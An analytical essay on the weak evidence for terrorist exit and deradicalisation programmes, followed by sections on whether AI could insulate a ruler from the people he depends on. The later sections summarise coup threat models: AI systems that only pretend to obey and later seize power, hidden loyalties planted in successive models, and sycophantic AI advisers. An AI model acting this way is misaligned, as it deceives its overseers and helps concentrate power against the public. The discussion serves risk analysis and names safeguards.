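The Desistance and Disengagement Programme, which began in 2016, works with people released from prison after terrorism convictions, people under special restrictions, and people who have returned from wars such as Syria's. It offers mentoring, psychological help and religious advice. Taking part is usually compulsory, and anyone who refuses while on licence, the supervised part of a sentence after release, can be sent back to prison.

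A caseworker is supposed to work out what attracts each person to extremism and address it. For a lonely 15-year-old, that might mean finding him a mentor and a football club. Channel therefore tries to strengthen pull factors early, before someone has comrades to lose or a criminal record that puts off employers. The Desistance and Disengagement Programme also offers pull factors, but combines them with the threat of prison.

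### Why success rates prove so little

The obvious way to test a programme is to compare its participants with similar people who did not take part, preferably with participants chosen by lot. Almost nobody has done this. *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence* (Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, 2024) lists the ethical and security problems of using control groups among the obstacles. An official who refused help to a dangerous man for an experiment would have to justify that decision if the man then killed someone. Researchers could avoid some of these problems by giving everyone a basic programme and assigning the extra parts by lot, or by using a lottery when there are too few places.

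Without a fair comparison, voluntary programmes look better than they are, because the people who volunteer were often leaving anyway. Suppose 100 people contact an exit organisation and 80 of them are out two years later. If 70 would have left without help, the organisation has helped only ten people leave, which is still worthwhile. Comparing the callers with members who never called would also exaggerate the benefit, since most of those members did not want to leave.

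Programmes that choose their participants create the same problem. Eight of the 34 that Muibu and colleagues examined served only people they considered low-risk, or turned away those they considered high-risk. Nigeria's Operation Safe Corridor is for "repentant, low-risk" men from the jihadist group Boko Haram. If few of its graduates return to fighting, that may be due as much to the admission rules as to the training. Only six programmes clearly accepted people regardless of risk, among them Pakistan's Sabaoon Center for young extremists.

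Faked change was a problem in the Yemeni programme, and it also arises in voluntary programmes because prisons often reward people for volunteering. Spanish prisoners who complete a voluntary programme can get ordinary prison conditions or a transfer closer to home.

Staff have an incentive to believe participants who say they have changed, especially if their funding depends on results. The Week's *Vast majority of deradicalisation programmes ‘ineffective’* reported in 2018 that many British schemes had evaluated themselves and claimed success rates above 90 per cent. The Behavioural Insights Team, a company then partly owned by the government, examined the schemes and found most ineffective. Many of them aimed to prevent radicalisation, so the finding is stronger evidence about self-evaluation than about exit programmes.

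### How many people a proper test would need

Even if researchers could assign terrorism convicts to a programme by lot, there might not be enough convicts. Suppose the programme halved the rate of terrorist reconviction, from 2.5 per cent to 1.25 per cent. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the reconviction rate without the programme and p₂ is the rate with it. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives the study a power of 80 per cent, which means that if the programme really does halve the rate, the study has a four in five chance of detecting it. With these rates, the calculation is:

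n = 7.84 × (0.0244 + 0.0123) ÷ 0.000156 ≈ 1,840

The two groups together would need nearly 3,700 people, but Belgium convicted about 615 people of terrorism in 18 years, even counting those convicted in their absence.

The groups need to be this large because reconvictions are rare. With 1,840 people in each group, researchers would expect 46 reconvictions without the programme and 23 with it, which is a clear difference. With 200 in each group, they would expect five without it and two or three with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

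A larger effect or a more common outcome would make the test easier, as the same formula shows.

| What the programme achieves | Rate without it | Rate with it | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves terrorist reconviction | 2.5% | 1.25% | About 1,840 |
| Ends terrorist reconviction completely | 2.5% | 0% | More than 300 |
| Halves reconviction for any offence | 18.7% | 9.35% | About 210 |

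Counting any new offence makes the study feasible, because the 420 people it would need is close to the number of Belgian convicts whom Vande Velde and Mine followed. But many of those convicts' new offences were traffic violations, which debates about jihad are not expected to reduce.

Several countries could pool their data on convicts to get a larger sample, but their programmes differ widely, and the average might hide the effect of a good one. Researchers could instead measure something that changes in most participants, such as their attitudes. A study of a few hundred people can detect such a change, provided they answer honestly.

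### The Tamil Tigers study

David Webber and colleagues took this approach in Sri Lanka, and theirs is still the strongest study of whether an exit programme changes people. The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, or Tamil Tigers, had fought since 1983 for a separate state for the Tamil minority. The army defeated them in May 2009, and the government then put thousands of surviving members into rehabilitation centres. About 12,206 people have been through the programme, according to a chapter in Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Combatting Violent Extremism and Terrorism in Asia and Europe*.

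The programme offered classes in subjects from mathematics to motor mechanics, along with psychological counselling. Successful Tamils, including businesspeople, athletes and film stars, served as mentors. The psychologists theorised that people join violent groups partly to feel that they matter. If so, a man who feels he matters as a mechanic or a father should need the cause less. In the terms used for other kinds of exit, the programme mainly tried to strengthen pull factors.

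According to Pacific Standard's *Deradicalizing Terrorists Can Work*, the researchers compared 490 detainees in the full programme with 111 in a minimal version. At the start and end of a year, the detainees answered five questions about their support for violent extremism and eleven about feelings of shame, humiliation and insignificance. Support for extremism fell among detainees in the full programme, and by more than among those in the minimal version. According to the McCain Institute's summary, detainees who felt less insignificant also tended to support extremism less and to be less nostalgic about their time in the group.

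The researchers also compared 179 former fighters with 144 Tamils from the community who had taken no part in the uprising. The former fighters were significantly less extreme.

This study is better than most because it includes a comparison with the minimal version. Both groups had lost the war and were locked up, so neither defeat nor detention alone can explain why one group changed more. But the researchers did not assign people to the two versions at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways that affected how much they changed.

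The most serious objection is that detainees had strong reasons to hide what they thought. According to IRIN's *Sri Lanka*, former fighters had to complete the programme to get an amnesty, and otherwise faced terrorism charges. Staff from the centres were present while detainees filled in the surveys, according to *Confronting the Truth about Sri Lanka’s Post-war ‘Rehabilitation’ Program*, a fierce attack on the study republished by the Tamil diaspora association Ilankai Tamil Sangam. The article also cites a United Nations investigation that named eight rehabilitation centres where torture and sexual violence took place. A scholarly chapter, *The Treatment of Former Combatants in Post-War Sri Lanka*, describes violations of detainees' rights during rehabilitation and after release.

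Detainees on the minimal programme were presumably afraid too, so fear alone would not explain the results. Fear could still explain them if people on the full programme were better at giving the answers staff wanted. That is quite likely, since they had spent a year with those staff learning which opinions earned approval.

The comparison with other Tamils has a similar weakness. After release, many former detainees had to report regularly to the authorities, who also visited their homes unannounced. They had more reason than neighbours who had never fought to be careful when a stranger asked whether violence was justified. Their answers may have been less extreme because their views were, or because they were more cautious.

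Many of the detainees may never have been very extreme. By the government's own count, only 1,351 of them, about 11 per cent, had held leadership roles or been heavily involved in operations or attacks. The programme also took in civilians arrested for allegedly helping the Tigers. Sapan News' *What has a little known post war rehabilitation programme for former combatants* (2026) mentions Thayaparan, a former medical volunteer at a government hospital.

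Others had been forced to join. In *Why People Enter and Embrace Violent Groups* (2021), Gómez, Martínez and colleagues analysed the main reasons 44 former Tigers gave for joining, and 17 named coercion. One recalled being taken by force on the way to school. People recruited this way had little ideology to lose, which might explain why former fighters were less extreme than their neighbours. It does not explain why the full programme produced a larger change than the minimal one.

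There are also doubts about the researchers' independence and about what the programme consisted of. The study describes the people who carried it out as unaffiliated with the Sri Lankan government. But Ilankai Tamil Sangam cites public sources that say one co-author, Rohan Gunaratna, advised on the programme and another, Malkanthi Hettiarachchi, led it. It also cites an independent survey in which detainees said they spent most of their time working or waiting for the next interrogation. If so, it is hard to know what the 490 people on the "full" programme received.

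The last objection is that the result may not apply elsewhere. By the time the programme began, the Tigers' leader was dead and the detainees had no army to rejoin. Webber and colleagues accept that detainees might have been less open to a new life if the war had continued. They also found that former Tigers who kept in touch with other ex-fighters were more extreme, and might be at risk if the call for a separate state revived.

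*Terrorist de-radicalization shows promise, comprehensive study finds* (2010) reports a similar conclusion from an earlier comparison of programmes in 15 countries, which found that they work best once the militants have lost political momentum. This fits the history of al-Gama'a al-Islamiyya, whose jailed leaders called off their campaign after the Egyptian state had largely defeated the group. A programme that succeeds with members of a defeated group may do much less for prisoners whose group is still winning.

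The study also measured what people said rather than what they did, so it is reasonable evidence that the full programme changed detainees' answers, and weaker evidence that it changed their beliefs. It can't show that the programme prevented violence, because almost nobody had the chance to go back. Not every graduate got the new life that the theory requires. Raja, a 34-year-old who had recently finished the programme, told IRIN that he did not regret the loss of the Tigers, but was struggling for money and wished there were better support.

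### What the systematic reviews found

Lewis and colleagues reviewed the evidence on case management, in which staff assess a person, plan and deliver suitable support, and decide when to close the case. Both British schemes work roughly like this. They did the review for the Campbell Collaboration, an international network that publishes systematic reviews of social programmes, and covered research published since 2000 in seven languages. To judge effectiveness, they accepted only experiments and the stronger kinds of quasi-experiment, which compare groups without assigning people at random, and they found no study that qualified.

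The team did find 47 studies of how casework is carried out. Cooperation between agencies came up in 34 of them, and staff expertise in 23. Too much emphasis on risk and a lack of resources were each mentioned as obstacles in 17. Staff were often reluctant to close a case, and there was little agreement on how to interpret a change in a client. Eleven studies considered whether compulsory or voluntary programmes are better but did not settle the question, though practitioners seem to prefer voluntary ones.

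This is useful to anyone running such a scheme, but a scheme can have excellent cooperation and well-trained staff and still make no difference to whether its clients turn to violence. In a later article on the same review, *Counter-radicalisation case management interventions*, Lewis and Marsden (2025) again conclude that effectiveness "remains poorly understood".

The Campbell team also checked whether casework reduces other kinds of violence, in case the findings applied to extremism. They found eight relevant reviews, with mixed results for mentoring and for multi-systemic therapy, which treats young people together with their families and the other people around them. Governments therefore can't rely on casework's record with other violence to assume that it will help extremists.

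Muibu and colleagues examined what psychological treatment exit programmes provide. Their scoping review, a survey of the existing research on a subject, narrowed 2,348 articles and reports to 67, which covered 34 programmes in 22 countries. The literature described only ten programmes well enough to show which therapy they used. It gave another ten only vague labels such as "trauma-informed", and for the remaining 14 it mentioned a psychological approach without giving details.

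It was not always clear who did the counselling. The researchers could confirm that psychologists, trained social workers or other health professionals delivered therapy directly in only 13 programmes. In one Nordic country, mentors who could not get access to psychologists ended up acting as therapists without training.

At least 24 of the 34 programmes were for people in custody, and the literature clearly described aftercare in only five of these. The true number is probably higher, because Singapore counsels people after release but is not among the five. Still, the count suggests that many programmes do most of their work before participants leave custody and face their old friends and a lack of money.

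No study had measured the effect of the psychological treatment separately. Participants usually got it alongside job training, and sometimes religious teaching, so even a good overall result would not show which part had helped. Muibu and colleagues also interviewed 18 practitioners, 12 of whom mentioned cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change habits of thought. The practitioners were describing what seemed promising to them, though they may well be right that the therapy helps.

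Some earlier reviews were more positive. Muibu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Jugl and others that found beneficial effects on behaviour and attitudes, and a review in which programmes with counselling reported better results than those without. The Campbell team used a stricter standard and looked only at casework, so the findings don't directly conflict. But averaging many weak studies does not remove a bias they share, so if most of them followed volunteers, the average will also be too favourable.

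Research on prisons and policing has similar gaps. A King's College London review of prison programmes, published by the research programme XCEPT (2022), found that relatively little is known about how prison makes terrorists more violent or more peaceful. Mazerolle, Eggins and colleagues (2020), in *Police programmes that seek to increase community connectedness*, searched for rigorous evaluations of police work with communities and found only one. That study covered 191 people, had a serious risk of bias, and concerned prevention rather than exit.

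An exit programme could be helping many people without any existing study being able to detect it, so none of this shows that exit programmes fail.

### What British auditors concluded about Prevent

The National Audit Office, which checks how the British government spends money, published *Reducing Radicalisation*, its report on Prevent, on 13 November 2026. The office found evidence that the programme has a positive impact on people who receive support, and praised the Channel panels for working well across agencies. But it could not reach its usual kind of conclusion on value for money, because it is "inherently difficult to prove" that Prevent reduces terrorism.

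The auditors examined early intervention, which is mostly Channel, but not Prevent's separate objective of getting people who have already engaged in terrorism to disengage. Most people referred to Prevent have never joined a group. The median age of those referred in the year to March 2025 was 16, according to The Week. The Children's Commissioner for England counted 4,715 referrals of children that year, 79 per cent of which closed without progressing through the programme. Evidence that Channel helps such people is of little use in judging what would help a man who has spent ten years in a neo-Nazi group and has to give up his friends and possibly his income to leave.

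Prevention is even harder to test than exit, because very few of these teenagers would have become terrorists even if nobody had intervened. If the figure were one in 1,000 and Channel halved it, researchers would need about 47,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Prevent has supported just over 6,000 people since 2015, according to the Home Office's *Prevent programme factsheet 2026* (2026).

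Much of the auditors' criticism was about management. According to the UK Parliament, referrals have risen in each of the last four years and reached 8,778 in the year to March 2025. A growing share involve no clear ideology, so panels are discussing more borderline cases and may treat similar people differently in different places. The auditors concluded that the Home Office had not done enough to understand or respond to this pressure, and saw little justification for its underspending.

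The Home Office gives councils small sums for Prevent work. *Home Office halves counter-terrorism Prevent cash for councils* (Merrick, 2026) reports that 27 priority areas will share £4.4 million in 2026–27, compared with 45 that shared £9.5 million in 2020–21. The total fell partly because there are fewer priority areas, but the average per area also fell, from about £211,000 to £163,000. Over the same six years, the Home Office underspent its Prevent budget by an average of 17 per cent a year.

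Two murder cases have shaped the British debate about Prevent, but neither is a good test of whether support works. Ali Harbi Ali, who murdered the MP David Amess in 2021, had been a Channel case years earlier, after his school referred him. Officials closed the case after one meeting with a specialist mentor, which is too little to show what Channel can do. Axel Rudakubana, who murdered three girls in Southport in 2024, was referred to Prevent three times but never received Channel support, so his case is about who gets support. Lord Anderson, a senior lawyer, examined both cases in *Lessons for Prevent* (2025). A year later the Home Office set up a cross-government taskforce to strengthen the programme, according to Civil Service World's *Home Office creates cross-government taskforce to bolster Prevent programme* (2026).

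### Usman Khan and the value of attendance

Usman Khan had far more help than either of them. In prison he completed the Healthy Identity Intervention, a course in which extremist offenders consider what they get from their cause and who else they might be. He also took part in Learning Together, a Cambridge University scheme in which students and prisoners studied together. After his release in December 2018, he was on the Desistance and Disengagement Programme. On 29 November 2019 he went to a Learning Together event at Fishmongers' Hall, near London Bridge, and killed Jack Merritt, who worked for the scheme, and Saskia Jones, who had volunteered with it.

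Khan's attendance at these programmes was poor evidence that he had changed. When a programme is compulsory, people who have given up violence and people who are planning an attack both attend, because both want to stay out of prison. Staff can therefore learn almost nothing from attendance, though a missed session might be a warning sign. Attendance at voluntary courses is only slightly better evidence if prisoners think taking part will help them get out or make life easier.

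Attendance does let staff observe people, and a skilled assessor may notice things that are not recorded in a register. But violence is so rare among released terrorists that even a very good assessor would often be wrong about the people they flagged as dangerous. Suppose 1,000 people leave prison and 25 of them will go on to commit a terrorist offence. An assessor who judges 90 per cent of each group correctly will flag 22 or 23 of the 25, but also about 98 people who are harmless, or roughly four out of five of everyone flagged. The assessor will also clear two or three future offenders.

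Programme staff also see only part of a person's life. According to evidence at the inquests into the deaths, MI5, the security service, had received intelligence before Khan's release that he intended to return to his old ways. Information about what a man says to other prisoners can be wrong too, but he has less reason to put on an act for them than for a psychologist who reports on him.

The attack does not prove that the programmes were useless. If the Desistance and Disengagement Programme halved the risk of an attack, some participants would still carry one out, and the people it stopped would never make the news. It is a mistake to judge the programme by one participant, whether he did badly or well. Learning Together had made this mistake with Khan, presenting him in one of its reports as an example of how the scheme helped people.

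## What AI-enabled power would insulate a ruler from

The British authorities could have sent Usman Khan back to prison for refusing to attend his programme. Nobody has that kind of power over a head of state, but rulers still have to take account of other people because they need their help. An insulated ruler, meaning one whose army, police, administration and economy run on AI systems loyal to that person, would not have to. No such ruler exists, but the case is worth considering because much of the pressure on militants to quit came from other people, such as comrades who let them down and partners who threatened to leave them.

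### Whom rulers depend on

Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, explains that dictators rarely control enough resources to govern alone. They need a "ruling coalition" of supporters who, together with the dictator, have enough power to keep the regime going. These supporters can also remove him. When Bashar al-Asad became president of Syria in 2000, his coalition consisted of his father's old comrades-in-arms, business elites and party officials.

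A ruler needs soldiers most in a crisis. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots in another city. The crowd of about 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to disperse the protesters. The protests spread, and the army refused to keep using force. Ceaușescu was under arrest within three days and dead soon afterwards.

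Officials can resist more quietly, by delaying an order or leaking it, and workers can strike. Taxpayers have some influence too, because a government that relies on taxes needs people to be productive. Rose Hadshar, who studies the effects of AI at the research organisation Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's state revenue, compared with about 70 per cent in the Gulf states, which give their people much less say. This may be because governments neglect people whose taxes they don't need, though Hadshar accepts that the difference could instead be explained by the strong democratic institutions Norway already had when the oil money arrived.

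### How autocrats lose power

Svolik identified how 303 authoritarian leaders lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. The count leaves out natural deaths, elections and orderly successions.

| What ended their rule | Leaders | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by insiders | 205 | Officers, ministers or party colleagues |
| Popular uprising | 32 | Crowds, often helped by soldiers who would not shoot |
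| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | Protesters and opposition groups |
| Assassination | 20 | Anyone who could get close enough |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | Another state |

Insiders and the public account for 267 of the 303, or 88 per cent. Security forces that always obeyed one person would close off most of these routes.

Coups have become less common. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that coups removed almost half of the autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s, but less than 10 per cent in the decade to 2012. The share removed by revolts rose from 4 to 12 per cent after the Cold War.

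Rulers who last a long time often keep power until they die. In *After Putin* (2022), Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied autocrats since the Cold War who had ruled for at least 20 years. Death in office ended 31 per cent of these reigns, revolts 24 per cent and coups 10 per cent. Among those who had concentrated power in their own hands, 40 per cent died in office, as did 50 per cent of those aged 65 or over. Some of this is selection, since a ruler whom insiders could easily remove would seldom last 20 years. But dictators can already become nearly impossible to remove without AI.

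The same study compared how such reigns ended. Rulers who died in office had elites who agreed on using repression. Uzbekistan's security services, for example, were willing to carry out Islam Karimov's orders to put down protests violently in 2005, and he kept power until his death. Rulers who fell had usually suffered high-level defections first. Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso lost several loyalists from 2010 on and faced a military mutiny in 2011, then resigned during mass protests in 2014. A ruler with an AI security force would not need anyone's agreement to use repression.

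Even a dictator's death tends to leave the regime in place. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) reports that 79 dictators died in office between 1946 and 2012, and that the regime survived through the following year in 87 per cent of cases.

Elected leaders who undermine democracy are easier to remove than dictators. *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit* (Corrales and Stokes, 2026) identifies 27 such cases since 1999, and in 20 of them the leader left office without becoming a dictator. Six lost elections, including Viktor Orbán in Hungary after sixteen years in power, and term limits stopped another six. These leaders left partly because the people they relied on would not have helped them stay. An elected leader with an obedient AI army could more easily ignore an election loss or a term limit.

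### The dictator's dilemma

Power over other people also makes it harder to learn what they think. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. A ruler who punishes disloyalty gives everyone a reason to seem loyal, so he can't tell supporters from people who are merely frightened. If he responds by punishing more harshly, they hide their views more carefully and he knows even less.

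The same fear distorts reports about everything else. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported enormous harvests because admitting to a poor one was dangerous. The state took grain on the basis of those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. Ceaușescu would presumably not have held a rally of 100,000 people if he had known what they thought of him.

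Kendall-Taylor and Frantz suggest that revolts bring down long-serving dictators partly because such rulers surround themselves with "yes men", lose touch with the public and make mistakes. This is plausible, but they did not measure how well informed the rulers were.

### How AI could replace the people a ruler needs

The best-known argument that AI could end this dependence is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar. Anyone planning a coup today has to persuade soldiers to take part. The argument concerns future AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy, and can control robots that do physical work. If such systems replaced soldiers, officials and workers and obeyed one person, that person wouldn't need anyone else's consent. He could later replace even the allies who had helped him take power.

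The argument is that this could come about in three ways. First, institutions might openly use systems that are loyal to their leader. In one scenario, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis, and the makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. Second, the head of an AI company could have its systems build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on until it reached the army's systems. Third, a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, hack military equipment or build weapons in secret.

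A coup would not require an army made up entirely of robots. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the other units stayed out. Davidson and his co-authors think safeguards could greatly reduce the danger. They recommend training AI to obey the law, dividing command of military systems among several people, buying from several suppliers, and checking systems for hidden loyalties.

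Hadshar said in December 2025 that power could also become concentrated without a coup. In her scenario, the United States still holds elections, but parties choose candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. Nobody has a job, so voters support whoever offers the best state handouts. A small group decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what the public reads. People can no longer strike, and the government no longer needs their taxes.

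This scenario produces a handful of powerful people rather than one ruler. They would still have to share power with one another, and insiders removed two-thirds of the dictators in Svolik's count. One member of the group would have to get rid of the others to become an insulated ruler.

### Four things that would have to be true

A fully insulated ruler depends on four premises:

1. AI systems can do the work of the people he needs.
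2. Those systems are loyal to him.
3. No rival has AI as powerful as his.
4. Other states do not intervene.

The first premise may take a long time to come true. Hadshar's interviewer pointed out that armies adopt new technology slowly and that manual work may be harder to automate than office work. Hadshar agreed that manual workers might gain bargaining power for a while, but she expects military competition to speed up adoption, as it did when the Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb in a few years. Slow adoption would delay a ruler's insulation without ruling it out. A better objection is that even almost complete automation may not be enough. If a ruler's power stations still needed 200 human engineers, a strike by those 200 could do more damage than a strike by most workers today.

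The AI's loyalty to the ruler looks like the weakest of the four premises. Forethought warns that governments might fail to notice that their military systems secretly serve someone else, and a dictator would have the same problem. He would no longer have to fear his generals, but he would have to trust whoever trained his AI. A hidden loyalty might also be worse than a disloyal general, because every copy of a system could turn on him at once. Forethought also considers AI systems that only pretend to obey, which might help a coup succeed and then seize power for themselves. The ruler could use other AI systems to check for disloyalty, but then he would have to trust those. Even if his AI did prove disloyal, he would not necessarily become answerable to the public.

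Rivals could also have their own AI, since several companies and governments are developing advanced systems. Almost everyone, including most of the rich and powerful, would lose if one person took control. Forethought replies that rising costs, government takeovers and AI that speeds up AI research could put one project far ahead. Hadshar adds that opponents might act too late because events were moving too fast to follow. These replies are more convincing within a country than between countries, because a president may be able to seize a domestic company's computers but not a foreign government's.

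Foreign intervention has become a more obvious risk since Forethought published its argument. The United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. *Maduro Captured* (Berg, 2026) calls this a significant tactical victory. *Assassinations unleashed under Trump haunt Iran war endgame* (South China Morning Post, 2026) describes his capture and the killing of Iran's leader as a new paradigm in international relations.

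But both men led countries much weaker than the United States. Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, pointed out that totalitarian regimes such as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had eventually fallen. Hadshar answered that rivals had conquered the first and outcompeted the second, and that a ruler who dominated the whole world would have no rivals. Foreign intervention is therefore a serious threat to an insulated ruler of a medium-sized country, but much less of a threat to one who controls the leading AI power.

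### Removal, cost and unwelcome information

Any of these premises could be partly true, so AI might protect a ruler in some ways but not others. Three kinds of protection are easy to confuse.

A ruler is insulated from removal when nobody can force him out. This insulation depends mainly on loyal soldiers and police, and it does not protect him from old age.

A ruler is insulated from the consequences of his decisions when they do little damage to him or to anything he wants. A ruler with a robot army and a human workforce could survive a general strike, but his factories would still stop. Even a fully automated state could lose a war or run short of imported parts.

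Frightened officials can insulate a ruler from unwelcome information without any AI, as they did in Mao's China.

The table compares Ceaușescu with three imaginary rulers.

| Ruler | Safe from removal? | Safe from cost? | Shielded from bad news? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceaușescu in December 1989 | No | No | Largely |
| Ruler with oil money and an unreliable army | No | Partly | If his officials fear him |
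| Ruler with an AI army and human workers | Yes | Partly | If his officials fear him |
| Ruler of a fully automated state with candid AI advisers | Yes | Largely | No |

The last of these rulers would be the most secure and the best informed. He could know exactly how much suffering a policy caused and still have no practical reason to change it. Whether that knowledge would affect his convictions is a separate question.

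### Whether AI advisers would tell him the truth

AI advisers could solve part of the dictator's dilemma. A provincial governor may lie about the harvest to protect his career and family, but an AI system has no career or family to protect. It could also estimate the harvest from satellite images without asking the governor. Opinions would be harder to measure, because people who know the state is monitoring them will still hide what they think.

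But AI systems can flatter people for reasons other than fear. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or praise them even when that makes an answer less accurate. It arises partly because developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and people often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it was too flattering. The company concluded that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users.

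*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) tested eleven leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the AI more.

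Those experiments involved ordinary people discussing their private lives, so they are only indirect evidence about a head of state reading military reports. Developers can also train models to be less sycophantic, and a ruler who wanted to win a war would have good reason to ask for that. Still, the findings suggest that he might not notice the sycophancy, since the participants preferred the advice that misled them. His approval would also matter most, so if his engineers kept adjusting the system until he was happy with it, they could unintentionally train it to flatter him.

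An AI system loyal to a ruler might still not tell him the truth. It could serve him by telling him that his plan will fail or by making him feel that it will succeed, and its developers would have to decide which counts as loyalty. If the system was secretly loyal to someone else, it could deliberately mislead him, and he might have no human advisers left to contradict it.

A cautious ruler could put the same question to several AI systems from different developers and investigate when they disagreed, as some dictators already do with competing intelligence agencies. This would help only if he wanted to know the answer. A ruler who used to dismiss ministers for bringing bad news could have an AI adviser retrained for the same reason, and more easily.

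## Which pressures to change course would remain for such a ruler

Research on extremists can only partly answer whether an insulated ruler would change course. Members of a movement usually change course by leaving it. A ruler could resign, but the people under him would care more about whether he changed the project itself, as al-Gama'a al-Islamiyya's jailed leaders did when they called off their campaign. No insulated ruler has ever existed to be studied, so the conclusions here are inferences from people in very different positions.

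Much of the evidence is also about what makes people leave, and many of those who left kept their beliefs. A ruler who stays in office can change course only by changing his methods or his aims. He also never gets the distance from his movement that prison gave Sarah, the former neo-Nazi.

The verdicts compare a committed ruler with an ordinary member, and assume that his AI systems obey him.

### Pressures from other people

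Distrust of leaders would not push an insulated ruler to change course, because he has no leader above him. He might lose respect for a dead founder whose doctrine he follows, but he decides how to interpret that doctrine.

Distrust of comrades would put less pressure on such a ruler to change course. Any companions he still has may betray him, but he can get rid of them, whereas a member who can't change his group has to leave it or put up with it. Stalin distrusted almost everyone around him, and he had many of his colleagues shot without giving up his project. He had to replace them, which a ruler insulated by AI would not need to do.

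His family would probably be the strongest human influence left on him, since an AI army can't make his daughter think well of him. But that influence would be weaker than it is for most members of extremist movements, because a member's wife can threaten to leave him. The ruler's wife would depend on him for her safety and could hardly go anywhere in the country that he didn't control.

Outside friends would also matter less, because everyone in the ruler's country is his subject and has reason to be careful around him. Foreign leaders are the closest he has to equals. If he ruled the whole world, the pressure from outsiders would disappear.

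Contact with victims would put less pressure on the ruler because he could avoid it. Unlike Sarah in prison, he would never have to share a room with people he hates. He would not hear from distressed subordinates either. Nazi commanders worried about how mass shootings affected their own men, which was one reason they turned to gas. That concern changed only the method of killing, not the aim, but an AI police force would not give the ruler even that feedback.

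### Pressures from the work and from time

A failed strategy would put less pressure on the ruler because other people would suffer most of the harm. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on what fanatics might do with advanced AI, argues that autocrats may be more willing to go to war because they stay safe while their citizens die. A ruler with AI workers and soldiers could also keep up a failing strategy for longer. He would still fail at some aims, such as making people believe in the prayers he forces them to attend. Honest AI advisers might tell him so, and he could then give up that aim or punish more people.

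Burnout would also put less pressure on the ruler to change course. He would not have to live in hiding or go without money, and he could leave most of the work to machines. Unlike a militant, who has to stop in order to rest, he could rest while his AI systems continued to persecute people.

The ruler would also face less danger, but this probably matters little, because fear of becoming a victim was among the reasons for leaving that terrorists cited least in their memoirs. Danger can even keep a ruler from changing course, because his own side may kill him if he compromises, as happened to the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995. An AI bodyguard would protect him just as well if he moderated.

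Such a ruler would still age and die if he had a normal lifespan. Most rulers take power well after the age at which ordinary offending falls, so ageing may not calm them much. Death would let a successor change the ruler's policies, even if the regime survived, as regimes usually do when a dictator dies. Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin three years after Stalin's death, and Deng Xiaoping abandoned much of Mao's economic system.

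Technology might prevent death from ending a ruler's control. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, radical life extension or whole brain emulation (running a copy of a person's mind on a computer) could let a dictator rule indefinitely. AI systems that kept enforcing a dead ruler's instructions could have much the same effect without any medical advance. A ruler who lived for centuries would have more time to change his mind, but also to get used to being obeyed.

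Better alternatives would no longer draw him out of office, since he could have almost anything he wanted while ruling. They might more easily draw him to a different project. A militant who wants to become a teacher usually has to give up the armed struggle, but a ruler bored with conquest could put the same machines to work on curing diseases.

Private doubt is the hardest pressure to judge. It would probably arise less often, because fewer people would prompt it. But an insulated ruler would not need hardliners' permission to act on his doubts, so his doubts would have more effect than those of a movement member or an ordinary dictator.

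| Pressure | Inferred verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of leaders | Removed | He has no leader |
| Distrust of comrades | Weakened | He can get rid of them |
| Failed strategy | Weakened | Others bear most of the cost |
| Burnout | Weakened | AI does the work while he rests |
| Danger | Weakened | AI guards protect him, even if he compromises |
| Ageing and death | Unchanged | Removed if life extension succeeds |
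| Family | Weakened | Relatives depend on him |
| Outside friends | Weakened | Almost everyone he meets is his subject |
| Contact with victims | Weakened | He can avoid them |
| Better alternatives | Removed for leaving office, strengthened for changing the project | He can do other things without giving up power |
| Private doubt | Strengthened once it arises | Nobody can stop him from acting on it |

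### What he would lose by changing course

In the investment model, commitment is satisfaction plus investments minus alternatives, and the results differ for leaving office and for changing the project. The scores below are invented, like those for the foot soldier and the commander, and a ruler again gives something up when his commitment to it falls below zero.

| | Giving up office | Changing the project after few deaths | Changing the project after many deaths |
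|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Investments he would lose | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| Alternatives | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Commitment | 14 | 2 | 8 |
| Commitment after a disappointment worth 3 | 11 | −1 | 5 |

Such a ruler would almost never give up office, because he would lose everything he had built and gain nothing he lacked. He could lose much less by changing his project, since he would keep his palace and his army whatever he used them for. A moderate disappointment might then be enough to make him change it.

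The ruler in the last column has killed many people for the cause. To change course, he would have to accept that they died for nothing, which appears in the table as an investment he would lose. Nobody has tested the model on rulers, but the example suggests that the best time for a ruler to change his mind is early, before he has done much that he would regret.

### The argument that he would rarely revise

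The case for expecting such a ruler to revise his project only rarely has four premises:

1. Most people who leave extremist movements do so because of other people or because of costs they bear themselves.
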